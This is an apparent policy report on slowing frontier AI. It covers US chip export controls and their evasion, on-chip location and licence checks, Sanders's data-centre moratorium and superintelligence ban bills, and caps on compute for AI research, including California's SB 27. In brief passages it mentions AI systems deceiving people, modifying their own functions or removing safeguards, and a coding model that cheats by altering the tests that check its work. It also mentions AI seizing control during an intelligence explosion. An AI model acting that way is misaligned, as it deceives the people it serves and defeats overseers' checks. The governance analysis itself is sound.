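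The controls did not cause all of the fivefold difference. Chinese models trailed before October 2022, and American companies have far more money to spend. Alibaba announced in February 2025 that it would invest about $53 billion in AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, while Amazon alone spent more than that on capital investment in 2025. Chinese companies may have budgeted less because they knew they could not buy the best hardware. Without the controls, China would have bought more chips, though probably not enough to catch up, and nobody has measured how many more.

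People who think the controls gave the United States a lead have good evidence that chips were scarce in China. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. Chinese buyers have also paid smugglers for chips and rented them from Malaysia, which they would be unlikely to do if they could easily get them at home. A shortage still matters after training, since a country with fewer chips can serve fewer users and run fewer experiments.

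Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that the controls reduced Chinese companies' computing but argues that they also pushed those companies to adapt. DeepSeek released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors, thanks to better memory management and training data written by other models. Huawei had already put an advanced phone on sale in 2023 despite controls on 5G technology. Chatham House concludes that any single point of control will be circumvented, and proposes adding limits on large training runs and checks on who uses frontier models through the cloud.

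DeepSeek is a weaker example than it seems of export controls driving developers to train models more efficiently. It trained DeepSeek-V3 in under two months on 2,048 H800s, which computed as fast as H100s but had slower links between chips, and which were legal to buy until October 2023. DeepSeek's engineers wrote special software to cope with the slower links, and that work was clearly a result of the controls. But cheaper training saves money everywhere, and American developers have pursued it without being subject to the controls.

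China was working on substitutes for American AI chips before the controls began. It set up a national chip fund in 2014, and Huawei released its first Ascend training chip in 2019. The controls brought Chinese chipmakers more customers. When the United States allowed sales of Nvidia's H20 to China again in 2025, Chinese regulators discouraged companies from buying it, and Huawei gained orders it might not have won on quality.

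From this evidence, I estimate that the controls delayed Chinese developers by months rather than years. Smuggling, rental and the 2022 loophole all shortened the delay. Whether a few months are worthwhile depends on their purpose. They can give American companies time to repair software before a rival's model can attack it, but they cannot permanently keep China from gaining a dangerous ability, or keep anyone else from gaining it once a Chinese developer publishes the weights.

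### What sellers and lawful users paid

Nvidia bore the most visible cost, with Huang saying in 2025 that its share of China's AI chip market had fallen from 95% to practically nothing. The lost revenue would have helped pay for new designs, and some of it now helps pay for Huawei's. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) makes the industry's case against the new bills and asks Congress to pass the defence bill without them. In *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, Chow (2026) reports that the Chinese government objects to the same three measures.

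The controls affect many people who have nothing to do with frontier models. The 2023 rule covered the RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games, because it scores about 5,300, and Nvidia had to make a slower version for Chinese players. A Chinese hospital that wants to analyse scans competes with DeepSeek for the same scarce chips. Under the November rule, a university in Brazil or Thailand may have to wait for a licence because other buyers in its country might resell. Wang (2026) notes in *U.S. to Clamp Down On AI Chip Loophole Ahead Of Trump Meeting* that the rule gives Lutnick wide discretion over which buyers need more safeguards, so a customer cannot easily predict the outcome.

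Frequent changes to the controls are themselves a problem because data centres take years to plan. Between January 2025 and November 2026, a Malaysian operator faced a quota, then its repeal, then a licensing rule. Chatham House argues that this inconsistency has made planning very uncertain for the allies the supply chain depends on.

### Checking where a chip is

Once a chip has left the seller, officials depend on paperwork and occasional visits to know where it is. Several proposals would build the limit into the chip itself. The simplest is a location check. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its circuits, and the server measures how long the reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so:

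**greatest possible distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2**

If a server in Singapore receives the chip's reply within 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. It cannot be in Hong Kong, about 2,600 kilometres away, because the round trip would take at least 17 milliseconds. A slow reply proves much less, since an overloaded network could also explain it. The method therefore needs trusted servers near every approved site. It would also fail if a smuggler extracted the key and answered from another machine. A chip that never goes online cannot reply.

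Nvidia already offers operators software called Fleet Intelligence for monitoring their chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an *MIT Technology Review* interview with Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor of the Chip Security Act. Foster said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that they could do what the bill requires. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Nvidia did not confirm Foster's account, and he said the company never put anything in writing.

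The Chip Security Act is less demanding than its supporters' descriptions suggest. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported chips, as far as practicable. The department would choose the mechanism, and either location signals or periodic audits at the buyer's site would qualify. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner who expects an audit can move chips in or out beforehand, and says nuclear inspectors come at short notice for this reason.

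The objection is a good one, and the act's wording leaves another gap. The duty applies when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it would not cover chips already abroad until someone transferred them. These may include hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips. In early December the act was still part of the defence package, and Congress had not yet enacted it.

A location check reveals little compared with other built-in controls because it need not show what the chip is calculating. Customers may still object to giving a foreign government or the seller a current map of their data centres. A military or a bank, for example, has reason to keep those locations secret.

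### Licences that expire

A stronger control would make a chip stop working unless its licence was renewed regularly. The maker would sell the chip with a licence for a fixed number of operations. A counter inside the chip would track how many had been used, and before they ran out the owner would request a new code, signed with a key that only the issuer holds. A licence for 10²² operations would last one H100 about 290 days at 40% utilisation. An owner who had smuggled the chip would not get a new code. The scheme does not need a constant connection, unlike a location check, because someone could carry the code to the site.

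Parts of this already exist. Intel has sold server processors with functions that customers unlock later by buying a licence, and phone makers can lock stolen handsets. No maker has publicly announced an AI chip that enforces export law by requiring renewals. The 2024 University of Cambridge report suggested a related measure, using cryptography to disable chips remotely in extreme circumstances.

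The holder of the signing key could shut down every chip that depends on it, by order or by mistake, and so could hackers who stole the key. A shutdown would affect hospitals and power companies as well as smugglers. Chips could also keep running without permission, because a thief with the key could renew any licence, and an owner with the chip in a laboratory would have plenty of time to attack the counter. Nvidia argued publicly in August 2025 that chips should have no kill switches or hidden means of access, because these would create weaknesses for attackers to exploit.

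A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain suspected security risks in the H20. Nvidia denied that there were any. If buyers believe that the US government can switch off their chips, they have a reason to choose slower Chinese ones. The United States would then lose both the sale and the ability to control the chips.

### Caps on links between chips

Large training runs need thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, while a single chip is enough for many ordinary jobs. The Cambridge experts therefore proposed limiting how many other chips each chip can connect to. Chips would connect at full speed within a permitted group, and slowly or not at all outside it.

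Slow links can lengthen training because chips must share corrections to every parameter after each step. In a simplified example using Llama 3-70B, these corrections total 140 gigabytes. An H100 can send them to its neighbours in about 0.3 seconds and an H800 in 0.7 seconds. A chip with a connection of 25 gigabits per second, the draft treaty's limit for separate groups, would take 45 seconds. If the calculation takes ten seconds per step, the H800's slower link hardly matters, but the 25-gigabit connection makes each step more than five times as long.

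The A800 and H800 are the closest thing to a real trial of a cap on link speed. Their links were slower, but the number of chips was not limited, and DeepSeek's result suggests that cutting link speed by about half was far too mild. These fast links also connect only the chips inside one server or a small group of servers. An effective cap would have to cover the ordinary network between servers as well, and training methods that need less communication would weaken even that cap.

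A strict cap on how many chips can be linked together would also hurt people who do not train AI models. The largest models no longer fit on one chip, so a company that only runs them must spread them over many. Weather forecasters and physicists link thousands of chips for simulations. Group size alone does not distinguish these uses from training runs, and exemptions would bring back the inspections that the cap was meant to replace.

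### Approval by several parties

The Cambridge experts also suggested that especially risky training runs should need the consent of several parties, as the launch of a nuclear weapon can. The chips would not start a large job until they received, say, two valid signatures out of three, from the developer's government, another government and an international body. No party could start the run alone, and any two could block it. Banks and software companies already use digital signatures in this way, so the cryptography is well understood, but no existing AI chip enforces such a rule.

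A large training run is hard to detect from a single chip, which handles only a small share of the calculation and multiplies tables of numbers in the same way whether it is training a model, answering questions or simulating a storm. To recognise a large run, the chips would have to send data to one another or to a central monitor, and a developer could split the run into pieces that each fell below the limit. Better monitoring would catch more of this, but it would also increase the risk of exposing trade secrets and users' data to inspectors. The Cambridge experts listed leaks of proprietary data among the risks of their proposals.

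A government can also use a veto for purposes other than safety. It might delay a foreign competitor's model until its own companies caught up, or demand a trade concession in exchange for its signature. The US government has already shown how easily this happens with export controls on chips, which are a simpler measure. It blocked sales of the H20 chip, allowed them again for a share of the revenue, and then sold access to a chip nearly seven times as fast.

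## Bills in Congress to halt data centres and ban superintelligence

Export controls restrict what American companies sell abroad, but not how much they build at home. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, proposed two bills that would add domestic limits. The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which he announced in March with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York, would halt the construction of AI data centres until Congress passes a set of safety and labour laws. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which he introduced in September with Representative Greg Casar of Texas, would outlaw systems above a certain level of ability and pause work on the most advanced systems below it.

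The moratorium limits data centres, which inspectors can easily find and count, but a data centre's size is a poor indicator of how dangerous the models inside it are. The superintelligence bill directly targets dangerous abilities, which are much harder to measure.

### A freeze on construction

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would ban starting, continuing or upgrading the construction of AI data centres from the day it became law, so work on half-built sites would have to stop. The bill covers any site whose owner uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It also covers any site, whatever its use, that can draw more than 20 megawatts and either supplies at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers or cools its hardware with liquid.

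An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, counting its share of the server and the cooling, so 20 megawatts can run about 14,000 of them. At 40% utilisation, they would finish a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in three weeks, but a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take more than five years. The power threshold therefore covers sites that could train a model of roughly GPT-4's size, as well as some that have little to do with language models. El Capitan, a liquid-cooled supercomputer that the US government uses to simulate nuclear weapons, draws about 30 megawatts and would count as an AI data centre.

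To lift the freeze, Congress would have to pass laws that require government approval of AI products before release, prevent AI from displacing workers, and give the public a share of the wealth it creates. The laws would also have to ensure that future data centres do not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or receive subsidies, and that they have local consent and create union jobs. Hardly any law could ensure all this, so read literally, the moratorium would be close to permanent. But a later Congress could repeal it, so the list is more a set of political demands than a legal barrier.

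Many of these conditions are unrelated to dangerous models. Noor reports in *Bernie Sanders and AOC introduce bill to pause building of new datacenters* that more than 200 advocacy groups had already asked Congress for a moratorium because of electricity bills and the climate. Sanders also wants to slow AI down, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026).

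The reporting rules reflect the same mix of aims. Every quarter, the energy secretary would publish each site's water and energy use, emissions, noise, wages and sources of finance, and could send inspectors to check. The list does not include the number of chips or the size of training runs, which a regulator worried about dangerous models would most want to know. The bill sets no fines or prison terms, but the secretary could make future permits depend on compliance.

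### What existing data centres could still do

The freeze would leave a great deal of computing power in place. At 40% utilisation, a site the size of New Carlisle could perform about 9 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year, roughly nine times the reported training compute of GPT-6 Astra. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, it would take more than a year before they reached the site's capacity, and better algorithms would let developers make further progress after that.

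The shortage would probably affect customers first. A developer that could not add chips would have to divide its existing ones between training and serving users, and it could protect its research by raising prices or limiting use. A freeze meant to slow the development of stronger models might therefore first make existing models more expensive for schools and hospitals. The moratorium does not address how developers divide their chips, but California's SB 27, a bill about the share of computing that goes to AI research, does.

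### How to define superintelligence

Sanders and Casar published a summary of their ban, but no bill text, when they announced it on 3 September. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines a superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

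The word "match" would have extended the ban to human-level AI. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it might be powerful enough to count as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. If Astra did count as AGI, the summary's definition would have covered a product already on sale.

The bill introduced on 23 September is narrower. To fall under the ban, a system must now beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). This seems to exclude a system that only equals people, but it leaves open which people and tasks to use for the comparison.

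If officials tested a model on 100 tasks and it beat the average adult on 80 but the best specialists on only 20, it would be a superintelligence compared with average adults but an ordinary product compared with specialists. The choice of tasks matters as much. Officials could quickly find hundreds of tasks that present models win if they counted translation between each pair of languages separately, but far fewer if they counted whole jobs, as Epoch AI's trial of six models suggests. It is also unclear whether a system that reasons no better than a person but works a hundred times faster counts as performing better.

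The alternative test, whether a system could disempower humanity, is closer to what the sponsors fear, but nobody can safely run it directly. Officials would have to infer the answer from how well the system can hack, persuade and plan long-term, and experts would disagree about how much ability in each is enough.

### Precursor characteristics in present products

The bill also names "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, and to modify the system's own functions. Casar described this part as a ban on systems that display them, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Stan, however, describes self-modification as a warning sign for officials to watch for. In the sponsors' earlier summary, an agency also supervises the removal of dangerous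 abilities, which fits Stan's milder reading.

The difference matters because many current products have these characteristics in some form. The table gives examples, with a narrower test officials could use for each.

| Characteristic | Products it might cover now | A narrower test |
|---|---|---|
| Helping to design weapons | A general assistant that explains chemistry well | Do novices get much further with the model than with textbooks and a search engine? |
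| Deceiving people | A poker program that bluffs, or a chatbot playing a character who lies | Does the model mislead its own users or operators when nobody has asked it to? |
| Modifying its own functions | A spam filter that retrains itself, or an agent that writes its own tools | Can the system change its weights or remove its safeguards without approval? |

A ban on the capacity to deceive would be especially broad. Any model that can write a convincing crime novel can also write a convincing lie, and a developer could hardly remove that skill without damaging the model's command of language. Training can make a model less likely to lie to its users, but the model would still be able to deceive them.

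Self-modification is similarly hard to define. Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted to forbid their human-level machine to rewrite its own code, which is a fairly clear rule for one program on one computer. But a model that helps write the training code for its successor does not modify itself, and this may be the kind of self-improvement that most worries the bill's supporters. A reading of the term broad enough to include it could also cover ordinary programming assistants.

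### Testing a system that does not exist yet

Under the bill, developers of advanced AI would have to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before starting work and get its approval before release. Developers can state in advance how many chips they will use and what data they will train the model on, but they cannot reliably predict what the model will be able to do. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty limits compute for this reason.

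Developers could test unfinished versions of a model at intervals and stop when one came close to the prohibited level of ability. This works if abilities grow gradually and the tests detect them, but users often get more out of a model after release by giving it better instructions or new tools. The summary's clause about systems that someone could easily modify would have covered some of these cases. It would also have made developers responsible for changes they had not thought of, and a court would have had to decide what "easily" meant.

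This uncertainty matters because the penalties are severe. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face forced dissolution, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Sanders and Casar compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. According to their summary, these punishments would apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the rules. American courts normally require intent for an attempt, which might protect a developer whose model turned out stronger than expected.

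It would also discourage developers from testing their systems thoroughly, because a company that suspected it had built a banned system could lose everything by running one more test and recording the result. Mandatory tests by outsiders would reduce this problem, as would lighter penalties for developers who promptly report what they find. According to the summary, the agency would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, which is possible only while someone controls every copy of its weights.

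For the temporary pause, the bill instead sets a numerical threshold. Stan reports that the pause covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. GPT-4 took about twice that in 2023, and GPT-6 Astra took nearly a hundred times as much. The threshold is ten times the cap in the draft treaty and a hundredth of Aguirre's cap.

Compute is easier to check than deception, but it is a poor measure of danger. The pause could cover a large video generator but miss a small model built to design viruses, which only the rule on precursor characteristics could stop. The threshold would also weaken as methods improved. If efficiency triples annually, it would take about four years for developers working just below the threshold to match a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. At Ho's more recent guess of a tenfold annual gain, it would take two years.

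### Medical uses and the length of the pause

Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke of the technology's potential for "medical breakthroughs". He is probably right about specialised programs. Training AlphaFold took about a fifty-thousandth of the computing threshold, and a hospital could train a program to read scans with far less than 10²⁵ FLOP.

His claim is less convincing for general-purpose models, which can read the medical literature, write analysis software and suggest experiments. Because the pause concerns development, doctors and researchers could presumably keep using the versions already on sale, but they would have to wait for stronger ones. The moratorium would also affect medicine, because it has no exemption for data centres that serve hospitals or laboratories.

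The pause could be long, because it would end only when the new department was fully staffed and had set clear rules, and government agencies rarely fill every post. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in July 2010, took a year to open and issued its main mortgage rules in January 2013. On a similar schedule, the pause would last two and a half years.

The condition on staffing also gives the president a great deal of control. A president who opposed advanced AI could prolong the pause by leaving jobs empty, while one who opposed regulation could quickly fill them with people who would write lenient rules.

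### Competition with China

The usual objection to a pause in one country is that developers elsewhere will continue. Casar acknowledged that some people in the technology industry resist a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. He replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry", Roll Call reported. This is a good argument against self-regulation, but it does not address the worry that developers in China would continue.

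The sponsors give a fuller answer in both bills' provisions on other countries. The superintelligence bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department towards an international ban, and Sanders urged Trump to seek limits with Xi. The moratorium would forbid exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. The sponsors argue that this export ban would stop a global race (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

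The export ban goes much further than present controls. To qualify for exports, a country would need a comparable law covering subsidies, labour standards and local consent as well as safety, so Britain and Japan would probably fail along with China. Since American data centres could not upgrade either, Nvidia would have few lawful buyers left for new AI chips. This would slow AI in most of the world, though Huawei could sell some of its limited output to the countries Nvidia could no longer supply.

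The best open-weight Chinese models trail American ones by only a few months, so a pause of two and a half years would give Chinese developers ample time to catch up. They might progress more slowly without new American models to imitate, and they would still have less computing power, but neither bill could make them stop at the American level. The moratorium bill's findings quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as supporting a slowdown. Both supported one only if other countries slowed down too, but the moratorium would take effect whatever other countries did.

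Whether a pause in one country is worthwhile depends largely on which danger seems worse. For someone who thinks any superintelligence would escape control, slowing the leading developers helps even if others keep going, because it probably delays the first such system. But the same pause gives up an advantage if the main fear is that China will lead. Trump takes this second view and told the UN in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

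### Support and prospects

Some employees of AI companies support the ban. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not gamble on it. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but called for a more measured approach. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, have proposed a much milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, which Common Dreams says would provide only voluntary guidelines for using agents.

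Congress had passed neither of Sanders's bills by early December 2026. The Senate sent the moratorium bill to its commerce committee in March, and Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version in June with nine cosponsors, all Democrats. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The Democrats' victory in the November elections may bring the bills more attention, but Trump could veto them, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

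Efforts to freeze data centre construction have made more progress locally than in Congress. By March, more than 100 communities had adopted moratoriums and 12 states were considering them, according to Senator Bernie Sanders's office. A county can refuse a data centre without deciding whether the models it would run would be superintelligent, but the developer can then apply to build in a neighbouring county.

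## A cap on the share of computing used for AI research

In 2026 several researchers proposed a cap on the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities research, which is work meant to make AI more capable. Companies could go on buying chips, but they would have to use the rest of their compute to serve customers, check for misuse or study safety, or leave it idle. People would keep the models they have, perhaps at lower prices, and wait longer for better ones. A freeze on data centres, by contrast, would probably hurt customers before it slowed research.

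A cap on the share of computing used for AI research would cover work that a limit on training runs misses, including research done by AI agents. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that when its agents were given research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. Nearly all of that use is inference, so an inspector looking only for large training runs would miss it.

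### The staff letter and Amodei's essays

According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter in July 2026, Pacing the Frontier, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress and wants to slow it, responded in August by proposing rules that the United States could adopt alone. One would reserve at least 70% of a company's compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. Another would let companies do AI research only with models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

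Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September and a second part on 30 November. The second part proposes a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve its successors. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which models build their own successors without human intervention or understanding, but still allow routine uses such as writing code that filters data. Anthropic would experiment with a 14-day wait. He also supports mandatory testing, outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, and a government power to block dangerous models. But he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

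Plans for pacing differ widely. For instance, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed limits on pretraining loss the same month that involve no fixed wait. Leicht complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (2026) that nobody knew what pacing meant or how it would work. Until that changed, he wrote, opponents would attack plans that nobody held and supporters would promise benefits that might never come.

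### Keeping accounts of compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for a cap on research compute. Most of the plan covers how to track companies' chip use, because companies do not currently publish verified accounts of it.

Each company would log every job that runs on its chips, with the type of chip and the hours used. For a research job, the log would also include the owner's name, the code and data, and a pointer to any agent that started the job. For a customer's request, it would include the customer's access key, the model, the number of tokens and whether the text is later used in training. It would also include the conversation, unless the customer has a contract under which the company stores nothing.

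The company would then convert hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else. The company would publish the shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its conversion rates, an estimate of its error rate, and descriptions of about 30 projects it had classed as not improving capabilities. It would choose those projects at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used. An outside auditor would check the disclosure.

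The random sample can be a strong check on disguised capabilities research, even with only 30 descriptions. If such research uses a tenth of the compute in the sampled category, the chance that at least one description concerns it is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. If it uses a fiftieth, the chance is 45% for one report but 91% over four reports, which would cover two months. A company could still describe a disguised project misleadingly, so the auditor would also need to read the code.

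Dean and Larsen concede that this basic method is too weak to verify a slowdown, because a binding cap would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even under such a cap. If that means 6% of all compute, a company that reported a research share of 15% might be using 21% of its compute for research. That is two-fifths more research than the rules allow, but far less than a company would do without a cap.

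A company might also use chips that the auditor does not know about. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that hidden compute would undermine almost any scheme for slowing AI, including a waiting period, since a company could run a forbidden model on chips that nobody watches. An auditor therefore needs a complete inventory of chips as well as a breakdown of their use. Even that would not be enough if an outside firm did research with the company's own products and the company then bought the results. Two rivals could also use each other's models for research, and each would record the other's use as serving customers. Where a contract forbids storing conversations, the auditor could not check them for such research.

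To discourage false reports, Dean and Larsen want companies to include the disclosures in the safety frameworks they already publish under California law, and later in their financial filings, where a false statement carries real liability. Executives could still lie, and staff could mislead them, but a chief executive who has to sign the figures has good reason to check them.

### Before and after the cap

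The blog version of the plan, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), illustrates the shift with a hypothetical company.

| Use of compute | Without a cap | With a cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used in training | 2% | about 1% |
| Serving customers, all other | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
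| Research with little effect on capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The second row counts towards capabilities because customers' conversations help to train the next model. The company's total for capabilities therefore falls from 66% to 20%, while its compute for customers rises about two and a half times. Users would get lower prices, higher limits or faster answers, if enough of them wanted more AI at a price that covers the electricity. This benefit to users is the main advantage of the cap over a freeze on data centres.

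### How long the delay might last

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They use the term for a period of very fast progress that begins when AI takes over AI research. They think a year is most likely too short to prevent AI from seizing control, and would use the time to arrange something more durable, such as Scher and colleagues' treaty.

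A simple calculation gives a similar figure. A fixed share of a growing total also grows, so a capped company eventually gets back the research compute it gave up:

**lag in research compute (years) = log (old share ÷ capped share) ÷ log (yearly growth of total compute)**

By the estimates in *From AGI to ASI*, cheaper hardware and higher spending together multiply compute by 3.75 a year. Cutting the share from 66% to 15% divides research compute by 4.4, which sets the company back log 4.4 ÷ log 3.75 years, or about 13 months. A company that secretly used 21% would be set back about 10 months. The calculation leaves out human researchers, whom the cap does not affect, and the company's freedom to drop its least promising experiments first, both of which would shorten the delay. Slower research would also leave the company with weaker AI researchers the following year, which would lengthen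 the delay.

Safety research often produces methods that also make models more capable. When the group modelled the stricter 5% allocation in August, it also assumed that this spillover was equal to another 5% of compute. If the spillover is larger, any cap on capabilities research would achieve less than its percentage suggests.

Lifland used the group's model of AI progress to estimate the effects of the measures in Amodei's second essay and of postponing a single training run. The table compares these median estimates with Larsen and Dean's.

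| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 | About a year, to an intelligence explosion |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | 2 months to full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days | 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same two milestones |
| Starting one pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

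Delaying a pretraining run by six weeks achieves so little because research continues in the meantime, and the run then starts with six weeks' worth of better methods. Lifland calls such a stock of unused improvements a software overhang, and warns that it could lead to a sudden jump in ability or that China could steal it. A cap on research compute also slows the discovery of those methods.

These figures all come from one group, which favours slowing AI and expects it to automate AI research soon. Lifland considers them very uncertain, and his estimate for the longer waiting period rests on generous assumptions, namely that it begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. If people continue to do most of the research for several more years, a waiting period before using new models would hardly slow the work. A cap on research compute still would, because people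 also need chips for their experiments.

The AI Futures Project found that a constant cap delays progress mostly while models are still relatively weak, whereas a rule that restricts research to older models slows progress more at higher levels of ability. The group prefers the delay to come late, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI can help more with safety research.

In principle it prefers a direct limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would require that chance to stay below, say, 1% a month. (American aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours.) Such a rule would let a company go faster if it adopted safer methods. But there is no accepted way to make the estimate, companies would press the assessors for a low one, and a hostile official could use a high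 estimate to punish a company. A percentage of compute is a worse measure of danger but is much easier to audit.

### What counts as capabilities research

Dean and Larsen put any work with a positive effect on capabilities under the cap, even if it also makes models safer. This includes experiments with algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training stronger models, and running existing models for any of these purposes. They admit that the definition has many edge cases, but think the exact boundary matters little as long as a company cannot get large gains in capability from work outside the cap.

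The boundary matters more to safety researchers. Suppose a coding model sometimes cheats by altering the tests that check its work. Training it to stop makes it more honest and more useful, so the work counts towards the 15% under this definition. A company at its limit would have to choose between that work and building a stronger model, and competition would push it towards the stronger model. Exempting such work from the cap would protect it, but companies could then easily label ordinary product development as safety work.

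The AI Futures Project's August proposal is meant to avoid the problem by requiring publication. A company would have to spend a minimum share of its compute on safety research and publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. It could still label capabilities research as safety research, but it would bear the whole cost and share the benefit with its competitors. The group would start with a minimum of about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if all of it went to capabilities, and raise it to perhaps 25% once the system worked.

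The group concedes that companies would keep their best code and newest methods out of research they had to publish, so the safety work might not apply to their real models. Publication would also give any capability gains to developers abroad, who would not be under the cap.

### California's SB 27

On 7 December 2026 State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, or SB 27, which would add a research cap and a waiting period to California law. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sponsors it along with two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe the bill's provisions in detail in *Analyzing SB 27*. They support the bill and have advised the Secure AI Project on it, though they list many faults.

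The bill covers a "very large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and spent more than $1 billion, including staff pay, on frontier AI research in the past 12 months. Becker said it would apply to the five fastest-moving developers but did not name them, according to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026).

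From 1 April 2027, such a developer could use no more than a set percentage of its compute for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. The bill would also impose a waiting period after each change to a frontier model's weights. During this period, the developer could train and test the model, serve it to customers or use it for safety and security, but could not use it to automate frontier research. Customers would therefore get a new model before the company's own researchers could use it fully. The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the waiting period blank.

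The California Office of Emergency Services would review both limits every quarter. From July 2027, it could also slow progress in other ways or require a minimum share of compute for safety. It would first have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options, according to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*. Developers would publish monthly reports on their models' abilities and compute use, with surveys of how much AI speeds up their employees' work.

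Lifland and colleagues worry most about an exemption for models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP. With better methods, a new model below that threshold can probably already outperform a larger one that is several months old. A company could therefore do its research with small new models while its larger ones were delayed. It might also avoid the research cap, since the bill counts only research on models above the threshold. This could also bring the company's counted spending below $1 billion, which would exempt it from the law altogether.

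Independent checks of the monthly reports would also start late, on 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap, and the regulator could not carry out audits itself until then. The bill measures computing in operations but lets each developer choose how to count them. Suppose half of a company's chips train models at 40% of peak speed, while the other half serve customers at 10%. If the company counts the operations its chips actually perform, training takes 80% of the total. If it assumes that every chip runs at peak speed, training takes 50%, so the company could meet a much stricter cap without changing how it uses its chips.

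Only the attorney general could enforce the law, through court orders and civil fines. The maximum fine for each day of each violation would be $1 million or a percentage of global revenue, whichever is greater. That percentage is also blank. It matters more than the $1 million because a single continuing violation at $1 million a day would come to $365 million a year, and companies that spend tens of billions on chips might pay that much for a lead over their rivals.

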